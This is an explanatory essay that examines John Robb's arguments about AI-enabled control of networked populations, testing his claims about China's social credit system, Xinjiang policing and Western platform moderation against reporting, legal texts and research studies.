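# John Robb on China's social credit system and AI-enabled control of networked populations

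## Who is John Robb, and what ideas does his argument rest on?

John Robb is an American writer on war, technology and politics who publishes the newsletter *Global Guerrillas*. Since at least 2019 he has argued that online networks, helped by artificial intelligence (AI), could hold a whole population to one set of approved views. He treats China's social credit system as an example of this danger, and he sees the same tendency in Western platforms' moderation and Western speech laws. He calls the outcome he fears the Long Night, in which AI-driven surveillance enforces a single orthodoxy and punishes dissent.

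The social credit system is a set of government records, blacklists and local schemes that Chinese authorities use to try to reward trustworthy conduct and punish breaches by companies and people. Beijing launched a six-year plan for it in 2014, according to International Intrigue's *China’s new social credit rules just dropped*. According to iiab.live's *Social Credit System*, a copy of Wikipedia's 2023 article, the system is fragmented and deals mainly with businesses, although many people outside China imagine a single central system aimed at individuals.

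### Career

Robb studied astronautical engineering at the US Air Force Academy and became a special operations pilot, with five years in counterterrorism. He then earned an MBA at Yale and joined Forrester, a technology research firm, where he covered the internet from about 1995. In 1997 he co-founded Gomez Advisors, which measured how reliably online banks and brokers handled transactions. From 2001 he spent about three years running UserLand Software, which built early blogging tools around RSS, a format that lets readers subscribe to websites. In an October 2020 interview, Voices of VR's *Networked Tribalism*, Robb recalled that a page of RSS summaries looked much like a Twitter feed, except that his users ran their own sites. Facebook and Twitter later centralized the same idea.

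John Robb says he started the Global Guerrillas blog in 2003, and he published the book *Brave New War* in 2007. In April 2026, he wrote on the blog that he had drafted a paper on autonomous weapons for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2016, and that Pentagon officials had weakened it with revisions. In 2021, he testified to a Senate subcommittee about who should own personal data.

At Forrester, Robb also learned to write what he calls frameworks, simple models for executives whose old assumptions had stopped working. He told Voices of VR that a framework didn't have to be perfect, only close enough to help executives make a decision they were stuck on. That standard is reasonable for consulting but low for forecasting the fate of whole societies, and most of Robb's ideas below are models of this kind, illustrated with examples.

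### Open-source insurgency

Robb based the first of these models on the Iraq war, where American forces were fighting an enemy with no single command. He counted about 70 groups, including jihadists, nationalists, Baathists (members of the former ruling party) and criminal gangs. Many of them hated one another, but they fought as if they belonged to one movement. Robb thought this resembled open-source software, where programmers with no common employer improve a shared body of code.

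Robb explained how the groups coordinate in a 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 19*. They unite around a "plausible promise", one simple goal that all of them can accept despite their other differences. In Iraq the goal was to drive out the United States, and the groups didn't have to agree on what should come afterwards. They learn by imitation. When an attack on a new target or with a new kind of bomb works, the press covers it or the group posts its own video, and other groups copy the method until it stops working. By then, somebody has found another. Robb compares this to ants, which leave a chemical trail to food that other ants follow and strengthen. Biologists call such indirect coordination stigmergy, and it doesn't require anyone to give orders.

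Robb also estimated how fast the insurgents adapted. He said they found an answer to each new American defence against roadside bombs within two weeks, while the $3 billion American programme took three to six months to produce each new defence. If both figures are right, each defence worked as designed for only about 8 to 15 percent of the time before the next one arrived. He gave no source for the figures, and it is unclear how to measure his claim that the Iraqis innovated more in six months than the Irish Republican Army did in twenty years.

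Robb had already published his strategic conclusion by October 2005, in a *New York Times* op-ed that Military.com excerpted in *"Open Source War" Hits the Times* (2005). He argued that any attempt to out-innovate the insurgency would most likely fail, and that the remaining option was to answer one loose network with another by relying on Kurdish and Shiite militias. He found this depressing because the militias might let Washington claim victory and leave but could then persist for decades.

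*Brave New War* added a theory of targets, which holds that small groups with cheap technology do best when they strike the networks a society depends on, such as oil or power, because one broken link can cause damage far beyond the cost of the attack. Reviewing the book in 2007, Small Wars Journal described this "systems disruption" as the guerrillas' basic strategy against nation states. In Robb's later work, dependence on a network also matters for individuals, because if a person cannot live normally without it, whoever can cut the connection has power over that person.

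In *Money for old rope?*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Maria (2010) criticized the theory for "gee-whizz, tech-determinist hyperbole", though she allowed that there might be sharp insights underneath. Her objection about determinism matters most here because Robb later applied a model of armed groups in an occupied country to voters in a democracy.

### From Iraq to American politics

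Robb told Voices of VR that he first saw the open-source pattern outside war in a Colombian protest movement against the FARC guerrillas, and then in the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. In 2016 he saw it in Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

Robb called the movement behind Trump the Insurgency. Its plausible promise was to put Trump in the White House, and its supporters agreed on little else. Hundreds of online groups produced jokes, images and lines of attack, and Trump repeated to his Twitter followers whatever had caught on. Rutt had written software to follow one of these groups, the Reddit forum The_Donald. Robb put its membership at 300,000 and Rutt put it at 600,000, so the figures are rough. Rutt said that few ideas began on the forum. Users brought them from rougher sites such as 4chan and voted the best ones up, and partisan websites, Fox News and finally Trump might then spread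 them. Robb classes all this as maneuver warfare, in which one side changes the subject so fast that the other cannot organize a response. The Democratic campaign had more money, more staff and better databases, but it moved as slowly as a bureaucracy.

The Resistance formed to oppose Trump, and Robb thinks it took on that role because the press and the Democratic Party were failing at it. It wages what he calls moral warfare, which attacks an opponent's cohesion instead of his ability to think. Its members, who gathered mainly on Twitter, point out conduct that violates their values. Others join in the outrage, and the argument gradually settles into a consensus. They then enforce the consensus by pressing companies and government departments to comply and by calling out individual officials and employees within them. Robb compares this enforcement with social credit in China.

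In 2019 he saw some good in both movements. He argued that governments could no longer easily tax or regulate wealth that moves across borders, and that a network able to shame a company over its drug prices might succeed where they had failed. The Insurgency, in turn, could break up a consensus that had become too strict. He has since renamed the two movements the Red Network and the Blue Network. In *The Pursuit of Chaos*, Robb (2025) writes that the first Insurgency faded after the 2016 election because a network with a single goal falls apart once it reaches that goal. The Red Network of 2024, he writes, relied instead on hundreds of large professional accounts, which decided what spread.

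In 2019 Rutt objected that the right would probably build moral networks of its own, and that there might eventually be ten such groups, each trying to shame companies into different behaviour. No single orthodoxy could win under those conditions. Robb replied that the right would remain mostly disruptive and that networks tend to crush rivals within their own space. His later writing gives Rutt some support. In October 2025 Robb wrote that Israel had used censorship and political pressure to suppress American opposition to the war in Gaza, including protests at universities. If that is so, several competing parties can use enforcement.

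### Coherence

Coherence is Robb's term for the degree to which a society shares values and can decide together. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a society needs coherence to make effective decisions but can have too much of it. In his view, Russia is near the low end of the scale, where constant disruption lets corruption flourish, and China is moving towards the high end, where nobody may voice an idea that disturbs the existing order and the country stagnates. The United States is between them, pulled both ways by its two networks, and Robb considered that the best place to be. He thought too much coherence was a greater danger than too little, because networks reach it too easily.

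Robb's argument draws on a scheme by the political scientist David Ronfeldt, who in 1996 divided the ways societies organize themselves into tribes, institutions, markets and networks. Robb treats each as a way of making decisions. Nationalism is the modern form of the tribe, and it gives strangers enough trust in one another to accept the same information. When that trust breaks down, people reject whatever the other side reports, true or false. Networks are the newest form, and so far Robb has seen them do two things well. They disrupt decisions, as in his example of the Insurgency, and they form a consensus on values, as in his example of the Resistance.

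Robb's simple scheme is hard to test because he gave Rutt no way to measure coherence. His placements of Russia and China are therefore impressions. Russia also jails its critics, so repression alone does not distinguish one end of the line from the other.

### Networked tribalism and the global village

Robb had hoped that open-source politics might do some good, but by 2020 he saw it turning into networked tribalism, his term for online political groups held together by opposition to a shared enemy. In a 2021 OODA Loop interview, *John Robb on Hyper-networked Tribes, Digital Sovereignty, Digital Identity, Digital Rights*, he described how such groups form. People online face too much information to read closely, so they scan it for pieces that fit a pattern they already hold. A tribe begins to form when millions of people build such a pattern together, rather than each making sense of the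 news alone.

In April 2026 Robb contrasted networked tribes with older ones, whose members told stories about their origins and what they had survived together. Members of a networked tribe collect evidence against an enemy, treating every news item as further proof of the enemy's wickedness, until outsiders seem less than human. Robb uses this to explain the attempts on Trump's life and the 2025 killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

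Robb's dates for networked tribalism do not quite agree. In the 2026 post it emerges during the 2016 campaign, but in 2020 he had presented it as a new phase that came with COVID. Kent Bye, the host of Voices of VR, compared Robb's idea with a study by Zachary Neal, who found growing polarization in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. Much of that period came before social media, so the networks may have sharpened a division that was already well advanced, rather than caused it.

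Robb takes his belief that a new medium changes how people think, and therefore how they govern themselves, from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. On this view, printing helped to produce modern bureaucracy and science and to break up the universal church, and the internet will have effects on the same scale. Robb says that networks are "rewiring our minds", but he does little to demonstrate it.

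Robb also uses McLuhan's phrase "global village" as a warning. The global villagers in his 2026 post are "narrow-minded, petty, vindictive, greedy" and ready to burn witches and heretics. Such a village has little need for police because neighbours watch and punish each other, and Robb's account of the Resistance in 2019 describes much the same behaviour on Twitter. In his argument, control can therefore begin among users rather than with a government, with companies and officials taking it up later.

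### What Robb has said, and where

Robb has said little about social credit directly, and his fullest remarks are spoken ones from 2019, in a rough transcript that neither he nor Rutt has revised. Many of his newsletter posts sit behind a paywall, with only the opening free to read. The statements that bear most closely on China and on networked control are these:

- 2019, interview: on The Jim Rutt Show, Robb discusses social credit, the Hong Kong protests and Chinese pressure on companies.
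- October 2020, interview: he explains networked tribalism to Voices of VR.
- September 2021, Senate testimony: Robb (2021), in *Making Big Data Work for Us*, argues that big data will be a boon or a bane depending on how Americans handle it now. He told the senators that China and Europe had clearer approaches to data than the United States, according to IPWatchdog's *Senators Tear into Facebook and Google Reps During ‘Big Data, Big Questions’* (2021).
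- October 2021, interview: he tells OODA Loop that the Long Night would closely resemble what is happening in China.
- August 2022 and June 2024, paywalled posts: Robb (2022), in *The Perma-War*, and Robb (2024), in *Permawar*, present China as an American opponent over trade, Taiwan and computer chips.
- April 2025, paywalled post: in *The Pursuit of Chaos*, Robb dates his idea of the Long Night to 2017.
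- May 2025, free essay: Robb (2025), in *Framing a Conflict With China*, describes two capitalist countries competing to dominate the global network, and does not mention social credit.
- December 2025, paywalled post: in "The Long Night Returns", Robb forecasts AI systems that monitor and score every individual.
- April 2026, paywalled post: "Tribal Terrorism" contains his latest account of networked tribalism.
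- June 2026, paywalled post: in "Hollow State End Game" he argues that Britain has lost the national loyalty that made its institutions work and is turning to "networked tyranny", meaning rule through networks and AI by a state that has lost its legitimacy. He names China as an exception to this hollowing out.

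## What does Robb say about China's social credit system, and does the real system fit?

Robb gave his fullest account of China's social credit system in 2019 on The Jim Rutt Show, after Rutt called China neo-fascist and asked what its leaders were trying to do. Robb accepted the label but used it in an unusual sense. He sees fascism as a way of organizing large companies, and social credit as a tool China uses to keep them, and everyone else, in line.

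### Fascism as a form of organization

Robb compared the three major political systems of the twentieth century by looking at who ran their large organizations. Under communism, a single bureaucracy ran everything. Under democratic capitalism, a limited government left many corporations free to compete, and the Cold War and the difficulty of working across long distances kept them fairly loyal to their own countries. Fascist governments kept the corporations but joined them to the state. The government set a national goal and the companies worked towards it, negotiating with one another more than they competed. Workers belonged to one large union, which won high pay and owned cruise ships for its members. Leaders held the system together with militarism and appeals to national identity.

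Robb thought China had rebuilt this form in response to globalization. In his account, world trade and the internet let Western companies escape their governments' control, and managers began to think of a global audience instead of their own country. China's leaders wanted strong companies without that loss of control, so they lined the companies up behind the state and had them help build a patriotic, Confucian social credit network in which nobody may raise certain subjects or criticize the government. Robb calls this alignment, meaning bringing companies, people or AI systems into line with an approved set of views.

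His example was Hong Kong, where mass protests against Beijing's influence were under way. Robb said the Chinese government was pressing companies to fire any employee they recognized among the protesters and to cut off the protesters' supporters. The protesters, whom he saw as an open-source network, responded by defacing the shopfronts of companies that had sided with Beijing. He saw this as a street battle over who controls companies. He also cited the NBA, an American basketball league that had just given in to Chinese pressure, as proof that the method worked on foreign firms.

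Robb named no company that had dismissed a protester and described no case in which a social credit record played a part. Beijing would hardly need such a record to put pressure on a company, because it decides who may sell to 1.4 billion people and can threaten the company directly. Rutt likewise said the NBA retreated because it wanted the Chinese market. Robb's definition of fascism is also very wide. It would cover the American and British governments during the Second World War, which set national goals and steered large companies towards them, though neither country was fascist.

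Robb's claim that China no longer runs on a single bureaucracy is better supported. Knight (2025) reports in *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis on the origins of social credit, that the private sector grew from nothing to more than two-thirds of Chinese output. The ruling party therefore needs some way to direct companies it does not manage.

Robb returned to the problem three years later in *Gleichschaltung* (2022), named after the Nazi policy of forced coordination, which he considers the secret of fascism's strength. The Nazis passed three laws to bring the whole population into line with their ideology, and in practice they did it by directing attention to threats at home and abroad. The regime first stripped people who disagreed, or whom it classed as a threat, of their jobs, businesses and standing, and later attacked and killed them. Robb argues that this gave a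 capitalist economy the common direction of a communist one without the cost of central planning, because companies and citizens followed a national story rather than individual orders. The weakness he sees is that fear fades, so the regime had to keep finding larger threats and acting against them more violently, which led to the Holocaust and world war.

The free opening of that post is about Germany and does not mention China, so it isn't a description of social credit. But it suggests a test. If China worked by Gleichschaltung, its system for enforcing alignment should single out political enemies.

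Robb's fear of too much alignment also explains why he put China at the opposite end of his coherence scale from Russia. In 2019 he believed that China had only begun to lock down, and that it would stagnate if social credit completed the lockdown. In Russia, he said, Vladimir Putin used disruption to keep opponents off balance while amassing a fortune that Robb had seen estimated at $200 billion. He called both countries doomed. He preferred the unstable edge between the two extremes because a society there can agree on something and still reverse the agreement if it turns out to be bad.

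### Records and blacklists

According to Knight, the Chinese officials who designed social credit had a more ordinary worry. A long run of scandals had convinced them that the country had a crisis of trust. In 2008 alone, melamine in infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 other children in hospital, and about 7,000 badly built schoolhouses collapsed in the Wenchuan earthquake. People had once dealt mainly with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but in the new market economy they had to deal with strangers, while courts and regulators were still too weak to punish cheats. The Communist Party looked for a technological fix and settled on information about who had kept the rules.

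This is close to what Robb means by a lack of coherence, and he was right that the Party wanted to restore shared standards of conduct. But most of the standards concern debts, contracts and safety.

In *Untrustworthy*, an essay based on the Chinese legal texts, Daum separates the system into three parts. The first is financial credit reporting, which estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. The second helps regulators enforce the law. The third is moral education, which promotes honesty through publicity and local schemes. Daum warns against treating them as a single mechanism because they have different aims and methods.

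Most of the force comes from the second part, which works through government records. Agencies already hold records of licences, permits and penalties. Social credit combines these under each citizen's or organization's identification number and makes some of them public for a limited time. Regulators then inspect companies with clean records less often and watch offenders more closely, usually only within the same industry. A regulator can blacklist a company for serious violations, and agencies in other fields have agreed to act on the blacklist too. A company that sold tainted food may therefore struggle to get a licence to trade securities.

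The travel bans that made the system famous abroad come almost entirely from one blacklist, which the Supreme People's Court launched in 2013 for people who refuse to obey court judgments. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, writes that the court publishes defaulters' names and partly hidden identity numbers, and works with banks and transport authorities to stop them from buying plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. According to Groot, in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*, even the son of the billionaire Wang Jianlin was banned this way in November 2019 over an unpaid debt, and in some places public screens show debtors' faces when they are nearby.

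China Daily's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt* reported that by March 2019, the year of Robb's interview, the court had published blacklisted defaulters' details in 13.22 million cases and had signed agreements with 60 government bodies to punish them jointly. That is fewer than one case for every hundred people in China. In 2024 the courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4 percent fewer than the year before, while 2.821 million left the list through credit repair, the process for clearing a bad record (Zhitong Finance, 2025). The list therefore shrank by about 364,000 entries, which China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* called the first fall in ten years. The courts added 1.033 million entries in the first half of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025), but a court official told Cao that the number of people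 on the list fell again over the whole year.

If the system were tightening towards total control, the list would probably keep growing. Cao also reports a case that shows how far a determined debtor can evade the restrictions. A court had barred a man surnamed Gu from luxury spending, but he still bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and made 25 trips abroad. After the court froze his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. The authorities caught and convicted him, but a system that tracked everyone closely would have blocked his first ticket purchase.

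### Is there a score?

Robb said little about scores in 2019, but the idea that every Chinese citizen has a score shaped the foreign discussion he took part in. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, described a nationwide system meant to assess every Chinese citizen's conduct. A Fortune columnist complained in 2019 that a surprising number of Western correspondents thought the alarm "overblown".

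The correspondents were closer to the truth about the score. Daum found no mention of one in the 2014 plan or in any other high-level legal document on social credit. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also concluded that there would be no unified score for individual behaviour and that the original plan had never included one. The central government was instead building files on legal compliance, and even that work was hampered because agencies did not share their data well.

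Local point schemes and a private rating also helped create the impression of a national score. A few dozen localities set up schemes for "personal integrity" that deducted points for breaking the law. A drunk driver might lose points, but the criminal penalty mattered far more, and Daum reports that most residents didn't know the schemes existed. MERICS found that schemes which tried to steer behaviour beyond what the law required had ended or become limited. The private rating, Sesame Credit, came from the group behind the payment service Alipay. Literary Hub's *The Rise of China’s State Surveillance Machinery* recounts that such companies used people's shopping and payments to rank their trustworthiness, partly so that millions without a borrowing history could get loans. One Sesame executive, explaining the ratings to a Chinese magazine, used the example of someone who plays video games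 for ten hours. Such a rating does judge how people live, but a company devised it for its own customers.

Chinese officials and media have not always been clear about whether China gives its citizens a social credit score. The state magazine Beijing Review answered "yes" to that question, but then described the collection and publication of compliance records.

The system does include some scoring. In November 2026 China's planning agency and central bank published a national list of more than 200 rewards for trustworthy people and organizations. Wei (2026) reports in *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*, for the Xinhua news agency, that the rewards include extra points or a higher grade in public credit evaluations, fewer inspections, easier boarding at airports and membership benefits on internet platforms. Companies face more systematic grading. Xinhua reported in April, in *China to set up framework for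 corporate credit evaluation* (2026), that the government would unify the rules for evaluating their credit, partly to help small firms borrow. These official evaluations affect how the state treats people and businesses, but they are very different from a single lifelong score for each citizen.

### The 2025 guidelines and the missing law

In March 2025, eleven years after the original plan, China's Communist Party and government issued 23 measures to improve the social credit system. The State Council said the system should cover every type of entity under unified rules, and it acknowledged that existing rules were inconsistent and that agencies still shared too little information. Government departments were not yet using the same rules, so the Chinese state lacked the near-total coherence Robb imagined.

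Most of the new penalties fall on companies. Interesse explains in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that seriously dishonest firms can lose access to subsidies, tax breaks and the stock and bond markets. Regulators are also to draw up new blacklists for property, internet services, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. Robb's emphasis on companies therefore fits the system better than the popular picture of citizens being scored does. Because these penalties affect a firm's funding, officials could also use them to enforce political loyalty, although the stated grounds are dishonesty and breaking the law.

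The central government has meanwhile tried to restrain local officials. In December 2020, according to China Justice Observer, it told them to follow the law strictly and define the system's scope precisely to prevent abuse. The 2025 guidelines bar officials from blacklisting anyone without an explicit basis in law or regulation. A national list of permitted penalties followed in March 2026. Yicai's *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese business newspaper, presented the list as a way to stop local governments from inventing punishments and to keep one lapse from marking a person for life. New credit repair rules took effect in April.

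This history counts against Robb's claim that the system leaves no room for dissent. Knight describes reforms that officials made partly because of public criticism, and Daum notes that Chinese lawyers argued openly about whether the travel bans were legal. People can evidently object to how social credit works, though these examples don't show whether they can object to the Party itself.

No national statute governs the system. The government published a draft law in 2022, and China Briefing's *Building China's Social Credit System* says it covers government, business, society and the courts. NPC Observer reported that the legislature's 2023 five-year plan put the law in its second category, for bills to submit once conditions are ripe. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's programme for the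 year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), doesn't include it, even among the bills in early preparation. The legislature can depart from such plans, but a law before 2027 looks unlikely. Meanwhile, officials run the system, including its blacklists, through government documents and local rules.

### Speech, policing and Xinjiang

Robb's central charge was that social credit stops people from criticizing the government. There is a little evidence for this. *Does China Have a Social Credit System?*, a blog post by the pseudonymous plagueonbothhouses, cites a journalist at the Chinese magazine Caixin and says that China's internet regulator proposed a blacklist in July 2019 for people who post certain kinds of information online. The blog is a weak source, and it describes only a proposal. But the 2025 guidelines did bring livestreamers and other online creators under closer credit supervision.

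Daum points out that if social credit mainly helps officials enforce laws, it will also help them enforce bad ones, including those that limit speech. The censorship comes from the law and the police, and China would still have it without social credit. Robb was right that Chinese citizens risk punishment for criticizing their government, but he overstated social credit's role.

He made a similar mistake about Xinjiang, the western region where about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, live. When Rutt asked whether China's model might spread, Robb named social credit and the Uyghur re-education camps as two working parts of one system. They are separate, and the policing in Xinjiang is much closer to what Robb fears than a blacklist of debtors is. The Intercept (2022) reported that the government forcibly collects fingerprints, facial images and DNA from residents there. The region's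 police also use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants to give people risk scores, and they can detain someone for a pattern of behaviour without any specific crime.

The re-education system in Xinjiang also fits Robb's theory better than social credit does. Chinese technology firms have received billions of dollars in state capital since 2014 to build it, according to New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*. The state named an internal threat and paid private companies to work on it, which nearly matches Robb's definition of fascist organization. The treatment of Uyghurs as a threat also resembles his account of Gleichschaltung. His case would have been stronger if he had started from Xinjiang and left out social credit.

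Surveillance in the rest of China is growing as well. In November 2026 the internet regulator and ten other bodies issued rules for a national digital identity, which take effect in March 2027. According to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), police or other government channels will first verify an applicant, who then receives a permanent identifier recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital record whose entries are extremely hard to erase. An operator authorized by the regulator will run the system. Use is officially voluntary, but the rules encourage people to use the same identity for tax, transport, digital currency and logging in to apps, which could make it much easier for the authorities to connect a person's money, movements and online activity. Daum observed that social credit mostly rearranges records the government already has. The digital identity could link far more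 of a person's daily life without needing a score.

### Can China export the model?

In 2019, Robb could imagine China selling "coherence" or re-education as a service to other governments, and he thought Singapore might be interested. But he doubted that the whole model would work in most places, because he considered it too dependent on Confucian culture. Rutt expected would-be dictators everywhere to buy the separate tools, such as facial recognition. Robb thought even this would be difficult, because China could not package its solution as a ready-made product.

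Rutt's forecast has done better. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (anon57862721, 2025), which reposts a summary from the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, says that by December 2025 China was the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. This evidence is third-hand, and governments that buy Chinese cameras may use them only against ordinary crime, but exports on that scale are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese surveillance products suit only China. Rutt also gave an example of a transfer in the other direction, saying that the American company Cisco had helped China design its internet firewall. If so, equipment for controlling a population had already spread between two very different cultures.

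Robb's prediction about the full model has held up so far, though probably for a different reason than the one he gave. Knight shows that the designers of social credit borrowed from many sources, and places the system in a history that includes American and British credit ratings, so little about it is specifically Confucian. Another country would struggle to copy the administration behind it, in which courts, regulators, banks and railways all act on the same identification number. China itself has found this hard. The 2025 guidelines include plans to share credit data with partner countries, but Interesse describes these as an effort to win recognition for Chinese credit ratings abroad, with few practical details.

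Robb also predicted that China's AI products would seem clunky to foreigners. He argued that the quality of an AI system depends on how much data it learns from, and that China was collecting nearly all of its data at home, while Facebook, with two and a half billion users around the world, would learn what suited each population. The surveillance exports are already evidence against this prediction, since they are AI products with foreign customers. The surge of American users who joined a Chinese social app and, as Beijing Review reported, asked people there about social credit is also slight evidence against it.

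The argument made most sense for the AI of 2019, which ranked posts and chose advertisements based on what a platform's own users did. Developers of language models depend much less on data from their own users, because they can train on text from across the internet, in many languages. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, which others can download. A developer in Brazil or Kenya can then train the model further on local data, so the Chinese company doesn't need to collect that data.

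## Why does Robb compare Western platform moderation with China, and does the comparison hold?

Robb doubted that China could sell its system abroad, but he thought Western countries might build something similar on their own. He has made the comparison several times since 2019, blaming first online activists, then technology companies, then American progressives and European regulators, and in 2026 a failing British state.

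### Activists and companies

In 2019 Robb told The Jim Rutt Show that the Resistance was pressing technology companies to censor Trump and his supporters. He said it wanted them to remove commentators from YouTube, delete Trump's Twitter account and automate their censorship so that no movement like Trump's could rise again. He likened this pressure to social credit, which he saw as a war on anyone who criticized China. He thought both would punish people for departing from approved values. But he also thought that if the Resistance could set the values of American companies, they might stand up to Beijing better than the NBA had, because giving in would hurt them more at home.

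In January 2021 the companies did much of what the activists had asked. After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, the large platforms suspended his accounts and removed tens of thousands of others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol*. Parler, a small social network popular with the right, went offline when Amazon stopped hosting it. Robb told City Journal that the removals showed "networked corporations" now controlled the political system. He expected them to seek legitimacy by allying with left-wing online tribes and with the business and political leaders who meet at Davos.

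He also predicted no political backlash, for three reasons. The public had applauded the removals. If politicians tried to regulate the companies, the companies could threaten to let Trump and his banned supporters back on. And politicians would be afraid of firms that had silenced a sitting president.

Robb was right that a handful of companies could cut off a president's main channel to the public. But they acted after Trump had already lost the election, and he won the next one, so they did not control who governed.

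By October 2021 Robb was worried about the government as well. He told OODA Loop that members of Congress wanted to take over the companies' surveillance tools more than they wanted to reform them. He said Chinese companies obey their government, while American companies would probably act as partners to theirs. Neither country would need prison camps, he said, because it could use disconnection, his word for removing a person or group from the platforms and services that public life depends on. He thought this would reduce a person's income to almost nothing and limit their social life to people they could meet face to face.

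### Musk, Europe and the hollow state

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and let suspended users return, including Trump, as emptywheel notes. In *The Long Night Returns*, Robb (2025) credits Musk with stopping a slide that had looked inexorable, but says the purchase only delayed the Long Night. He thinks it is still advancing in the European Union in a "crudely bureaucratic" form. The American version had disconnected, blacklisted, and shadowbanned people (hidden their posts without telling them), while Europe relies on fines and arrests. Robb cites the EU's fine on X and the 30 people a day he says British police arrest for offensive speech.

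In June 2026 Robb offered a theory of why a Western state would do this. He argues that when a country discards nationalism, people attach themselves to competing identities that form quickly online, based on race, religion or foreign states. These groups distrust one another so much that the government's decisions become incoherent and corrupt. The country becomes a hollow state, which still has its institutions but no legitimacy, and it resorts to networked tyranny to stay in control. Robb says most countries other than China are now hollow, and that Britain has reached the last stage.

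Robb says that assaults by immigrants soared in Britain and that the government suppressed the news and data instead of changing its policies. The free opening of his post gives no figures for the assaults. His main example is a video of a 12-year-old girl in Dundee brandishing axes. By his account, the authorities arrested her and many people thought she was a right-wing fanatic, until a court convicted the man who had filmed her, and his sister, of assaulting the girls. If that is right, the case is also evidence against his claim, because a state determined to protect a false story would probably not have prosecuted the pair.

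Robb therefore thinks opposite causes produce a similar result. In China a strong state makes companies and citizens comply, while in the West weak states or private networks do. This could be true, since governments of very different kinds have censored their critics. But if strong states, weak states, companies and activists can all produce the Long Night, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. His exception for China is also doubtful, because the crisis of trust that Knight says led Chinese officials to social credit sounds much like Robb's hollow state.

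### How alike are the two systems?

The clearest difference is who decides. Chinese courts and regulators write the blacklists, and all answer to one party. In the United States each company sets its own rules, and a new owner can reverse them, as Musk did at Twitter. Other companies loosened their rules without being sold. Meta restored Trump's accounts in 2023 and ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. Later that year, YouTube offered some creators it had banned over COVID and election claims a way to return.

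American officials have sometimes tried to influence these decisions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress in 2024 that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed the company to remove COVID posts, including jokes. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that year in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. It also dismissed a challenge to federal pressure on platforms in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the removals they complained about, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

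A third ruling, *Moody v. NetChoice*, concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited moderation. The court returned the cases to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show, and that a state may not interfere just to make the mix of opinions fairer. American law thus protects companies from the kind of government direction that Robb describes in China. But it gives a banned user very little protection, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.

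The two systems also punish different conduct. Social credit deals mostly with debts, contracts and safety, while platforms judge what people say. In this respect Western moderation is closer than social credit to what Robb fears, and Chinese internet censorship would be a better comparison. Western moderation is still much milder, since Chinese police can detain people for what they post and an American platform can only remove them from its service.

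Penalties also spread much further in China. The court blacklist keeps debtors off planes and fast trains. Matt Devost, who interviewed Robb at OODA Loop, described a foreign retailer that quarrelled with China and then vanished from the internet there, so people could not even book a ride to its shops. An American ban usually applies to one company's services. January 2021 was an exception, because several companies acted against Trump and Parler within days, and Robb was right to find that alarming. Still, people banned from Twitter could open bank accounts and board planes.

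People could also go elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, used browsing records from 112,705 Americans to study what happened while Parler was offline. Activity grew on rival sites such as Gab and Rumble, and total activity on fringe social media rose. These users still had people to talk to, contrary to Robb's warning about disconnection, though someone who depends on a large platform for customers would lose far more by moving.

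Appeals are harder to compare. A Chinese debtor can leave the blacklist by paying or through credit repair, so the way out is fairly clear, though not always fair. Platforms have often removed people without a proper explanation, and Robb asked OODA Loop's listeners to imagine this happening to them. Meta has an outside Oversight Board, which in 2021 upheld Trump's suspension but criticized the company for leaving it open-ended. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Robb attacks, provides the strongest rights of appeal. It requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, hear complaints and accept review by an outside body, although that body's decision does not bind them.

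### Was moderation biased, and did it work?

Robb believes that moderation enforced progressive values, and it did affect conservatives more. In a study of 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 election, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But the Trump supporters had shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. To guard against biased ratings, the researchers asked panels of ordinary people to judge the sites, and the pattern held even when the panel was all Republican. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, concludes that unequal suspensions are not in themselves evidence of biased policies.

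A later study is less open to suspicion about who judged the posts, because it examined Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that users flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. Musk owned X at the time, so progressive moderators cannot explain the difference.

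These studies weaken the charge of systematic bias, but they do not show that the companies judged each case well. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop but reversed the decision within days. Facebook banned claims that the coronavirus was man-made, then lifted the ban in May 2021. In both cases a company stopped people from discussing an open question of public importance, which is the harm Robb warns about.

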